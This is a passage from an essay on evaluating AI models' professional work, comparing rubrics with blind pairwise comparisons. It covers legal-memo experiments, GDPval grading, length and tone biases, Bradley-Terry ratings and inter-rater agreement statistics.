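Pollitt also objected to adding up small judgements. Exam boards break questions into small points because examiners agree more when they award single marks for each, but he saw no reason why the total should match the quality of the whole. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) described the practice as preferring reliability at the expense of validity.

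Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether comparing essays improves the judgements. They had 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. In one study, experienced markers had compared random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. In another, 17 other examiners had each marked all the essays. Benton and Gallacher replaced the verdict of each comparison with an artificial one, in which the winner was the essay that one of the 17 examiners had given the higher mark. The artificial verdicts predicted the candidates' results in other English exams about as well as the real ones, so putting the essays side by side had not made the individual judgements any better. The advantage over ordinary marking came from collecting many judgements per essay and correcting statistically for strict and lenient judges, and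 both are possible with marks.

The comparisons didn't save time either. Each took 3.5 minutes, so an essay needed over 20 minutes of judging time. That is about as long as three rounds of marking, but the scores predicted other results only about as well as two rounds did. In a trial reported in *Marking reliability studies 2017* (2017), the full set of comparisons also took much longer than marking, although a smaller set would have taken about as long as marking and predicted equally well. However, the markers in Benton and Gallacher's data gave whole essays a mark out of 40, so their result is weak evidence about checklists with 20 or 30 items.

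### The case for rubrics

A rubric can show what a model gets wrong. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists for 11 kinds of professional work, with 26 items for summarising a legal case and 41 for drafting a statement of facts. For each item, one language model extracted the relevant content from the output, and another compared it with the same item in an expert's reference document. The tested models, none newer than early 2025, wrote something for over 67% of the required items, but the best one scored only 26.8% on a measure that combines how much of its content matched the reference and how much of the reference it covered. The models included the right kinds of content but got much of it wrong. A pairwise comparison, in which a lawyer only picks the better of two documents, would not record this.

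Rubrics also give an absolute result. *ProfBench* contains over 7,000 response-criterion pairs judged by professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. GPT-5, at a high effort setting, scored 65.9%, which at least shows that there was room to improve, as a 65.9% win rate over another model would not. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a similar point about marking students' mathematics, where a marker has to award partial credit to one solution and may have no other to compare it with.

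Finally, rubrics split one hard decision into many easier ones. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rubric scoring as a series of yes-or-no verdicts and lists benchmarks that use it, including HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Each task can have its own criteria, and a doctor who disagrees with a score can find the verdict that caused it.

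### Lawyers who used both forms

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts used both rubric scores and pairwise comparisons on the same 30 tasks, which came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included the kind of memo described above, which had a rubric of 23 criteria. Legal experts had written the rubrics and other experts had reviewed them.

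The researchers needed documents whose order of quality they knew, but using rubric scores or pairwise comparisons to set that order would have favoured whichever form they used. So they had Claude Opus 4.6 write every document from a prompt that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions per task at each level. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. When the researchers checked the levels with GPT-5.4, it preferred excellent versions to good ones 69% of the time, and good to intermediate 67% of the time. Other ways of creating the levels gave up to 90% agreement with the intended order, but the researchers chose a harder test to avoid a ceiling effect.

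The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received one document per level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two forms from task to task, so nobody judged the same task both ways. They could skip tasks outside their field. In each comparison, they had to choose one document as better. In total, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

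| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all verdicts on a task pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single-judgement win rate of the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking matches the intended order, −1 means it is reversed, and random orders average 0. For the single-judgement rate, a tie between rubric scores counts as half a win. Both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference in win rates is between 6.7 and 18.6 percentage points.

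Pollitt's point about standards cancelling out can't explain this gap, because each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three documents for the task. A strict lawyer was therefore strict with all of them. The gap must come from what the lawyers noticed, what the rubrics covered, or how the researchers built the documents.

### How 0.908 and 67% fit together

The ranking can reach 0.908 even though individual lawyers are right only about two times out of three, because it pools their verdicts. On average, 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels for each task. If each independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, the chance that a majority of the 17 do so is about 93%. The actual pooled verdicts put intermediate and good in the right order for 93% of tasks, good and excellent for 83%, and intermediate and excellent for 97%.

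The number of levels also affects the rank correlation. Three documents can be ranked in only six orders, and without ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping one neighbouring pair in the correct order lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The share of correct pairs implies that the comparisons ranked all three documents correctly for at least 23 of the 30 tasks, and each of those tasks contributes a correlation of 1 to the average.

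Pooling can't fix rubrics in the same way. With enough scores, each level's average reflects what the rubric rewards, even if that isn't what separates the levels. After pooling, rubrics put neighbouring levels in the right order for only 57% of tasks.

The correlation therefore makes the difference between the two forms look larger than it is for any one judgement. With 17 lawyers per pair, the relevant comparison is 0.908 against 0.150, but with only one lawyer it is 67% against 54%.

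### How much of it was length

The excellent documents were about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer document was the higher-level one, so a judge who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly.

Lawyers clearly didn't follow that rule, or they would have matched the intended order far more than 67% of the time. They may still have leaned on length, because they worked quickly. Benton and Gallacher's markers read about 300 words a minute. At that speed, a lawyer could read fewer than 600 words in 1.92 minutes, and half of the pairs differed in length by at least 595 words. Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, which saved some reading, but most lawyers must still have skimmed.

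Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by the same number of words that the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 750, the new target was 2,250. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the new versions replacing the old ones. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

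To split the effect, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

before = 50% + quality + length = 70.3%

after = 50% + quality − length = 43.7%

Length accounts for half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points, which is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Everything else accounts for the remaining 7.0 points, so with documents of equal length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time.

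That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. Much of the advantage of comparisons might disappear if both documents were the same length. The study can't confirm this, because nobody scored the rewritten documents with rubrics and the 300 pairs were not a random sample. The share of the advantage that remains after removing the effect of length is also uncertain, at 6% to 57%.

The lawyers may also have been right to prefer longer memos. A memo that covers an extra exception is longer because it is more complete, and an intermediate memo with three times the space may have improved. The test shows that the lawyers tended to prefer longer memos, but not whether the extra words were useful. Benton and Gallacher found no sign that comparisons favoured long essays more than marking did, but their markers knew the exam well and spent nearly twice as long on much shorter texts.

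### Whether the rubrics got a fair test

The supplied rubrics may have been poor at telling these documents apart. Yang and colleagues compared the points that documents at different quality levels received on the same criterion, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate documents, the excellent one got more points 14.1% of the time, the same 75.4% and fewer 10.5%. Some rubrics were also very short. One research task had only two criteria, which makes it hard to separate three levels of quality.

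In a sample of 84 criteria from five rubrics, 80% related to one of the six qualities in the prompts, mostly completeness. A memo earns the point for a criterion such as "mentions the tax consequences" whether it mentions them in passing or works out who owes what. Since the prompts also varied depth, judgement and nuance, lawyers could see differences that they had nowhere to record. That may be a general weakness of rubrics, as Pollitt would expect, or a fault that better criteria could fix, but the experiment doesn't show which.

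The intended order is also open to question, because it assumes that a model produces work lawyers value more when asked for excellent work than when asked for intermediate work. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the order in 56% of comparisons, against 74% for the 14 lawyers with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, applied different standards from the prompt's, or taken less care. Seven people are too few to tell, but an evaluator who thinks senior lawyers are the best judges has some reason to doubt the intended order.

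The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, which makes the better document easier to spot at a glance, but real memos are often thorough but unclear, or sharp but incomplete. When the researchers mixed the levels of the six qualities and had GPT-5.4 judge the results, comparisons still beat rubrics by 13 points. The researchers didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

### Model judges and the penalty problem

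Yang and colleagues also tested eight model judges, and all eight matched the intended order more often with pairwise comparisons than with rubric scores. The table shows five of them.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

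Claude Opus 4.8's high score doesn't show that it judges legal work better than the lawyers do. Always choosing the longer document would have scored 99.3%, so a high score may only reflect a stronger preference for longer documents. The researchers reversed the lengths for the lawyers but not for the models.

With rubrics, four of these five models did worse than a coin toss. For GPT-5.4, the cause was largely the penalties. Its average points were:

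| Level | Points earned | Deductions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | −1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | −2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | −3.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 gave better documents more points, but it also found more faults to deduct for, probably because longer documents give a judge more to object to. The two effects cancelled out. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which it scored the excellent document above the intermediate one rose from 37% to 83%. The lawyers' results hardly changed without deductions, so the problem was how the model applied them.

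### Writing a rubric that can show a gain

An evaluator can avoid several of these problems when writing the rubric. One way is to deduct points for the consequences of errors rather than their number, and to cap the deductions. An invented court case should fail a memo, as a failed blocker fails a submission in FrontierCode, but a fifth awkward heading shouldn't lose more points than the first.

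Criteria should also test more than whether a document mentions a topic. "Discusses tax" can become three criteria: the memo names the employees affected, estimates what they owe, and recommends what the company should do. Each is still a yes-or-no question, but a shallow memo will fail two of them. Pairwise comparison is better for qualities that can't be turned into yes-or-no questions, such as persuasiveness.

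Weights are also hard to set, because experts struggle to say whether a criterion is worth two marks or three. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) derives them from pairwise comparisons. A language model compares every pair of criteria twice, once in each display order, to choose which matters more for the task. If the two choices conflict, the criteria count as equally important. A formula then converts the results into weights. A lawyer could do the same for a short list of criteria.

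Finally, the rubric should be tested. Good rubrics take a lot of work to write (one of Ruan and colleagues' legal rubrics took experts over ten hours), so a short test is worth the extra effort. The evaluator scores a few pairs of documents, ideally of similar length, in which experts agree that one is better. If both documents get the same score on most criteria and the totals don't match the experts' judgements, the rubric won't detect a capability gain of that size either.

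### From wins to ratings

Comparisons need one more step, since a list of winners isn't yet a measurement. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena adopted and which Yang and colleagues fitted to each task with the three quality levels as contestants. It gives every contestant a strength *s* and assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

In an invented example, each pair of three models (Old, Middle and New) is compared 40 times. Middle beats Old 24 to 16, New beats Middle 22 to 18, and New beats Old 28 to 12. In total, Old has 28 wins, Middle 42 and New 50.

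Read separately, these results don't add up. In Elo points, Middle leads Old by 70 and New leads Middle by 35, so New should lead Old by 105. Their direct comparison gives 147. The model looks for the strengths that fit all 120 verdicts best. It starts with every strength at 1 and repeatedly updates each one:

new strength = total wins ÷ sum over opponents of [comparisons with that opponent ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength)]

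In the first round, Old gets 28 ÷ (40/2 + 40/2), or 0.70. Middle gets 1.05 and New 1.25. In the second round, Old gets 28 ÷ (40/1.75 + 40/1.95), or 0.65, because the formula now accounts for its strong opponents.

| Round | Old | Middle | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.34 |
| Settled | 0.63 | 1.03 | 1.35 |

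The ratio between two strengths is the odds that one beats the other, and those odds convert to Elo points as usual. Using the unrounded strengths, Middle leads Old by 84 points, New leads Middle by 48, and New leads Old by 132, so the first two gaps now add up to the third. The fitted chance that New beats Old is 1.35/(1.35 + 0.63), or 68%, close to the 70% in the data.

Fitting all the comparisons together also makes the estimates more precise, because New's results against Middle help to estimate its lead over Old. The standard error of that lead is about 47 points, compared with about 60 from the 40 direct comparisons between New and Old alone. An error of 47 points is small enough to be fairly sure New beats Old. New's 48-point lead over Middle has a standard error of about 46, so it could easily be luck. The standard errors for both leads are calculated as if the verdicts were independent,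 which they won't be if several judges see the same documents.

The model assigns infinite strength to a contestant that wins every comparison, and it can't put contestants on the same scale unless a chain of comparisons connects them. It also assumes a single order of merit, so if lawyers preferred New to Middle, Middle to Old and Old to New, the fit would average out a disagreement that the evaluator should know about.

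Pollitt recommended pairing contestants of similar strength, because a pair that splits 90 to 10 gives only 36% as much information as an even one. But choosing pairs according to earlier results makes the scores look more reliable than they are. In Benton and Gallacher's data, this adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, yet its scores predicted other exam results less well. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, found the same inflation across 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten random comparisons per item are generally enough to rank the items. That advice applies to ranking individual memos, but the result of comparing two models also depends on how many tasks they attempt.

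### Which form to use

Pairwise comparisons are the better default when the question is whether one model's work is better than another's and experts can recognise good work more easily than describe it. They are quicker, and the evidence from lawyers favours them even after a large adjustment for length. The evaluator should set the same word limit for both models or, failing that, report the win rate separately for pairs in which the preferred model's document was shorter. If a new model's wins disappear in those pairs, it may have learned only to write more.

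Rubrics are the better choice if the decision depends on a fixed standard, such as whether a memo can go to a client without a lawyer's corrections, or if the developer needs to know what to fix. They also suit work that must include certain facts, such as the deadline for a court filing. They are needed when both models may be bad, because one output can win a comparison even if neither is acceptable.

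Many evaluations need both kinds of answer and can combine rubrics with comparisons. Artificial Analysis uses both pass-or-fail criteria and comparisons in its test of office projects. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two outputs one criterion at a time, which keeps the comparison direct and shows where the winner was better. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria from the differences between two responses. *ResearchQA* (2025) collected both kinds of judgement from experts on research questions, and found that adding one type of rubric helped model judges predict the experts' preferences in seven of eight fields.

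For the memo, one group of lawyers could compare the old and new models' work, giving a one-sentence reason for each choice, while another group scores the same memos with a rubric. Using separate groups keeps the rubric from narrowing what the first group looks at, and keeps the first group's overall impressions from influencing the second group's scores. If both methods show a gain, the rubric scores show where it came from. If only the comparisons show a gain, the evaluator reads the lawyers' reasons. Reasons that name a real quality, such as a firmer recommendation, become new criteria for the next round, but if the lawyers mostly praise thoroughness and the new memos are longer, the evaluator reruns the comparison with memos of equal length. If only the rubric scores rise, the new model may be covering more of the required points but writing memos that are harder to use, so the evaluator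 should ask the lawyers which memo they would rather send.

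## Running a blind comparison: the case of professional work

The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues compared memos that all came from one model. When documents come from different sources, a judge who recognises a source may vote for or against it, whatever the quality of the work. A blind comparison hides the sources to prevent this. For professional work, the best-documented example is GDPval, the OpenAI test that Artificial Analysis later adapted.

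### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, ICLR 2026) covers 44 occupations, including auditors, software developers and social workers. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and are the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, and at least three reviewers checked each one. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

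A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced for it. In one example from *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), an auditor receives a spreadsheet of a bank's financial-crime figures and has to calculate a sample size, choose rows to test under seven criteria, and return a new workbook showing the calculations. The public tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

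The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They see the request, the reference files and unlabelled deliverables from a model and a professional. They rank the deliverables by how well they meet the request and explain their choice in writing. Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

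Each comparison took over an hour on average, compared with about two minutes for the lawyers in the memo experiment. At OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour, grading one model costs at least $79,000. OpenAI also built a cheaper automated grader, but still recommends human experts. Even with that much time, two human graders who judged the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement.

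### Reading the first results

Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models in the original test. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper's cost analysis uses win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o.

The 47.6% includes ties, though Arora took it as the share of comparisons in which graders preferred Claude's work. Including ties also raises the score a model needs to match professionals. If a share *t* of comparisons are ties, an equally good model wins half of the rest and scores (1 + *t*)/2. With 10% ties, parity is 55%, so a score just under 50% is further from parity than it looks. Counting each tie as half a win avoids the problem, because equal work then always scores 50%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard lists both wins alone and wins plus ties, which is enough to work out the half-credit score.

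Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. OpenAI showed some of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts in the same occupations. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new grader disagreed with the first and thought the model's work was better. The remaining 48% or so rated the work as usable but weaker than the professional's. OpenAI didn't regrade the wins, some of which would presumably have turned into losses, so it would be wrong to add the 23% to GPT-5's score.

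Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what a win rate is worth in time. Suppose a professional asks a model for the work, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If the model succeeds in a share *w* of tasks, then

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − *w*) × human time.

Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task by hand took 404. If we ignore the few minutes the model needs, using it saves time only if *w* is above 109/404, or 27%. Professionals would have worked at 0.87 times their unaided speed with GPT-4o and 1.12 times with GPT-5. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad result. The paper acknowledges that it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic result that gets through.

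### From 48% to 85%

Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% wins or ties in December 2025, a figure OpenAI attributed to expert human judges. This is the latest score that clearly comes from people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, without saying who graded the work.

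A model's win rate against the same human work has a ceiling. Patwardhan and colleagues argued that a win rate, unlike a test score, has no upper limit, but this is true only if evaluators keep replacing the opponent with a stronger one, as the paper suggests they could. Disagreement between graders may make the ceiling quite low. Suppose each grader independently picks the better deliverable with probability *q*, and there are no ties. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 71% when *q* is about 82%. A model that did better work than the professional on every task would still win only about 82% of the comparisons.

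This estimate is rough, because graders probably agree more when the gap in quality is large, which raises the ceiling, and ties raise the reported scores further. Still, models in the low eighties may have little room left to show improvement. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 Pro scored 82.0%. Yet early testers found the newer Pro model's answers significantly more accurate, better structured and more useful, according to the same announcement. They may have seen a real gain that the comparison with professionals could no longer show. The announcement doesn't mention blinding, so their judgment may also have been affected by expecting a new model to be better. A blind comparison of the two Pro models with each other could show whether the gain was real.

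Some reports correctly noted that OpenAI left GDPval out of its GPT-6 Astra launch, although there are two tests with similar names. The original GDPval had already disappeared by July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) listed only GDPval-AA v2, which Artificial Analysis runs. OpenAI's evaluation tables for Astra, published in September, had no separate row for either test. TNW reported that Astra had lost ground to GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, so a separate row would presumably have shown a decline. OpenAI did include the overall Intelligence Index, which counts GDPval-AA. It had also published the GDPval-AA v2 row in July, when Sol was 12 points behind Claude Fable 5, so it doesn't leave out every unflattering comparison. The launch post doesn't explain the omission.

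### Where the blinding leaked

OpenAI removed the models' names from filenames but left the style and content of the deliverables unchanged. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Technical faults may have been a bigger clue to which work came from AI. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Few professionals would hand in such files, so a grader who saw one could easily guess that AI had made it. OpenAI had also told all participants the purpose of the project, so the graders presumably knew that some of the work was AI-generated.

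The paper doesn't report asking graders which deliverable they thought was the model's, so readers can't tell how often graders recognized the model's work or whether that made them judge it more or less favorably. A grader worried about being replaced might mark AI work down, while one who uses AI every day might be more forgiving.

Even when both deliverables come from AI, graders may favour a particular company's model, and the signs that OpenAI listed differ by company.

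### Whether presentation swayed the graders

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate varied widely by file type, at 14% for plain text, 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint slides. These figures alone don't explain the difference, though graders may have favored attractive slides, and bare text may have exposed the model's weaknesses.

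These figures can't show that, because the tasks differ too. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that text deliverables tend to come from different occupations and kinds of work than other deliverables do. Models may be worse at those tasks, or the professionals may be better at them.

Comparing two models on the same file type removes some of this problem. GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain text, with 22% against 14%, but worse on Excel files, with 36% against 45%. The first version of the paper, by Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), said that Claude was especially strong on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. The ICLR version credits GPT-5 with following instructions instead. The reasons that graders gave for preferring the human work, which a model sorted into categories, support only part of either account:

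| Main reason for preferring the human work | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Missing content or files, or the wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% |

The percentages are shares of all 1,980 comparisons for each model. Claude had fewer formatting problems. But the difference in factual errors is only nine comparisons out of 1,980, which is too small to show that GPT-5 is more accurate. GPT-5 also left out required material slightly more often than Claude. The categories cover only about 15% of Claude's comparisons, but Claude lost 52% of them, so most of its losses have no category.

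Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing presentation. OpenAI told GPT-5 to turn its deliverables into images and check them for layout faults before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. But OpenAI also let the model fetch web pages and used a GPT-5 judge to pick the best of four attempts. Either change could have improved the content as well as the layout.

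Presentation probably matters to graders, but nothing here shows that it misled them. They had to choose the better deliverable, and a client can't use a slide with its text cut off. Layout would mislead graders if it made them overlook wrong figures. To test that, an evaluator could plant the same errors in a plain and a polished version of the same analysis. If graders find fewer errors in the polished version, the layout is affecting their judgement of accuracy.

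### Tone and length

Experiments of this kind have tested tone. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models answer requests more or less assertively, then compared the errors marked by paid online workers with those marked by experts. The workers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. They also gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall quality scores. The study used earlier, weaker models and non-expert judges, so the effect may be a different size for an auditor who spends an hour on a workbook. But current models are usually more fluent, and their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

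Tone affected even the workers' answers about errors, so simply asking about each may not separate accuracy from style. An accuracy question therefore needs to make judges check something, such as whether each total in a report matches the source spreadsheet.

Length can sway judges in a similar way, as Yang and colleagues' test with reversed lengths suggested. Evaluators can also adjust for it afterwards. In 2024, LMSYS, then the operator of Chatbot Arena, added length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley-Terry model. In its simplest form, with length alone, the adjustment is

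odds that *i* beats *j* = (sᵢ / sⱼ) × e^(β × difference in length),

where β measures how much voters favour longer answers and the evaluator estimates it from the votes along with the strengths. Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5, and writes 400 words more than the old one. If each extra 100 words multiplies the odds of winning by 1.05, length accounts for a factor of 1.05⁴, or about 1.22. The adjusted odds are 1.23, a win rate of 55%. After the LMSYS change, GPT-4o mini, a small model with heavily formatted answers, dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

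Adjusting scores for length can hide a real improvement, because a longer report may also be more complete. OpenAI also reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. An evaluator should publish both the raw and the adjusted results, because some users will want the longer report.

### What a model's name does

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers. An anonymous developer then put up a website where people could vote on pairs of answers from the two models without knowing which was which. According to VentureBeat, a small majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

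Some users evidently found that their blind votes didn't match their stated opinions. But the site didn't measure how much a name sways people, because nobody judged the same pairs with the names showing. The results also came from people who chose to share them. The developer had instructed both models to answer briefly and without formatting, so that voters couldn't easily tell them apart. This improved the blinding but also removed some of what people missed about GPT-4o, since many had complained about GPT-5's manner. Someone who liked GPT-4o's long, warm replies could consistently pick GPT-5's short ones on the site and still be right to want GPT-4o back.

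Measuring the effect of a model's name requires three randomly assigned groups of judges who see the same pairs of answers, one group with no names, one with the correct names and one with the names swapped. Suppose the new model wins 55% of comparisons without names, 63% with the correct names and 47% with the names swapped. The new model's name then raises an answer's win rate by 8 points, and the blind result is the fair estimate of the difference in quality. Such an effect may explain why Karpathy disagreed with his voters over GPT-4.5.

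### Running the comparison

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a new model writes better claims reports than its current one. The evaluator first writes down the exact question for the judges, because "Which is better?" leaves them to decide how much polish counts. "Which report would you rather send to the customer?" makes appearance a legitimate part of the answer. The evaluator also decides who judges, whether they can call a tie, and which result is the main one. Judges should compare the two models' reports directly, with some reports by experienced claims handlers mixed in as a reference. Comparing each model only with the claims handlers would run into the same ceiling as GDPval.

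Before showing the judges anything, the evaluator removes marks that reveal the source, such as filenames, the author field in a document's properties, and sentences in which a model names itself. Some habits are easier to prevent than to remove, so the evaluator can give both models the same template and tell them not to write in the first person. A script can replace em dashes in both sets of reports without changing the meaning. Having another model rewrite everything in a neutral style would hide more of the clues, but it could also fix or introduce mistakes, and the judges would no longer be reading the work that the insurer would get. OpenAI left its models' style alone for a similar reason.

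Next, the evaluator randomises which report appears first, separately for each judge and pair, and balances the two orders. If the new model wins 60% of the time when its report comes first and 50% when it comes second, the fair win rate is the average, 55%. Always showing the new report first would have added 5 points to that rate. The evaluator also randomises the order of the tasks, so that judges' tiredness doesn't affect the same ones every time. Patwardhan and colleagues write that "items were not randomized", but don't say whether this included the positions of the two deliverables.

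As with the memos, both models should have the same length limit, and the evaluator can repeat some comparisons with the lengths reversed.

Judges then answer the main question and say separately which report is more accurate and which is better presented. Preferably, different judges assess accuracy, using plain-text versions and the claim file and listing each error they find, so that layout doesn't affect their verdict. If the new model wins on presentation and ties on accuracy, the insurer knows it would be paying for better presentation.

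At the end, each judge guesses which report came from the new model and explains the guess. The guess has to come after the verdict, since asking earlier would make judges look for clues. It is tempting to treat every correct guess as a failure of the blinding, but a judge may have reasoned that the better report must be the newer model's. In an invented example with 200 judgements, the results might be:

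| Judge's guess | Judgements | New model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, because of a telltale sign such as phrasing | 40 | 58% |
| Correct, because the report was better | 70 | 90% |
| Wrong | 50 | 30% |
| No idea | 40 | 53% |

The new model wins 61% of comparisons overall and 78% among judges who correctly guessed the source. The 78% is weak evidence of bias, because most of these judges worked out the source from the quality and so preferred the new model almost by definition. Only the judges who recognised a telltale sign could have been influenced by knowing the source. They preferred the new model 58% of the time, against 53% for judges who had no idea of the source. With 40 judgements in each group, a 5-point difference is well within chance, so there is no sign that recognition swayed them, although the comparison could miss a moderate effect. If the judges who recognised a sign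 had preferred the new model 85% of the time, the evaluator would need to remove the sign and repeat the comparison with new judges.

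## Measuring disagreement and deciding how many judgements are needed

The insurer's evaluator had too few judgements to tell whether recognising a model had swayed the judges. The number of judgements a comparison needs can be calculated, and the calculation depends partly on why the judges disagree. Judges who disagree because half of them are skimming need different treatment from judges who disagree about what a good report looks like.

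### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It can look excellent when the judges have almost nothing in common. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two programs that a technology company was considering for its chat assistant. Each program had to flag questions too controversial for the assistant to answer, and both checked the same 7,795 questions:

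| | Program 2 lets through | Program 2 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 lets through | 6,720 | 988 |
| Program 1 flags | 23 | 64 |

They agreed on 6,784 questions, or 87%. But Program 1 let 98.9% of the questions through and Program 2 let 86.5% through. Two programs that flagged questions at random, at those rates, would agree 0.989 × 0.865 + 0.011 × 0.135 of the time, or 85.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges fill:

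kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.870 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857), or 0.09, which is barely better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The evaluator finds the expected disagreement by pooling all 15,590 verdicts, regardless of who gave them, and working out how often two drawn at random would differ. The pool contains 1,139 flags, so they would differ 13.5% of the time. The programs differed on 13.0% of the questions, which makes alpha 0.04. Alpha is lower than kappa because kappa takes each judge's flagging rate as given, while alpha counts the difference between the rates as disagreement. Alpha also works with more than two judges, and when each judge sees only some of the cases, as in most large evaluations.

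In a pairwise comparison, if the verdicts split about evenly between the two sides, chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. The 71% agreement among GDPval's graders therefore gives a kappa of about 0.42, close to the 0.41 for trained writers judging the quality of prompted passages.

This shortcut fails when one model wins nearly everything. Suppose each judge independently picks the new model on a random 90% of pairs. Two judges will then agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Chance predicts the same rate, so kappa is zero even though every judge prefers the new model overall. A kappa of zero here means only that the judges don't agree on which pairs are the exceptions. Evaluators should therefore always report the win rate with kappa.

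### When judges agree for the wrong reason

High agreement shows that the judges are responding to the same thing, which may not be quality. If every judge always picked the longer document, kappa would be 1, its maximum.

Kraus and Kroll retell a story from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999) about UCLA researchers who wanted to classify violence on television and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the resulting classification put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime show, a grouping few viewers would accept.

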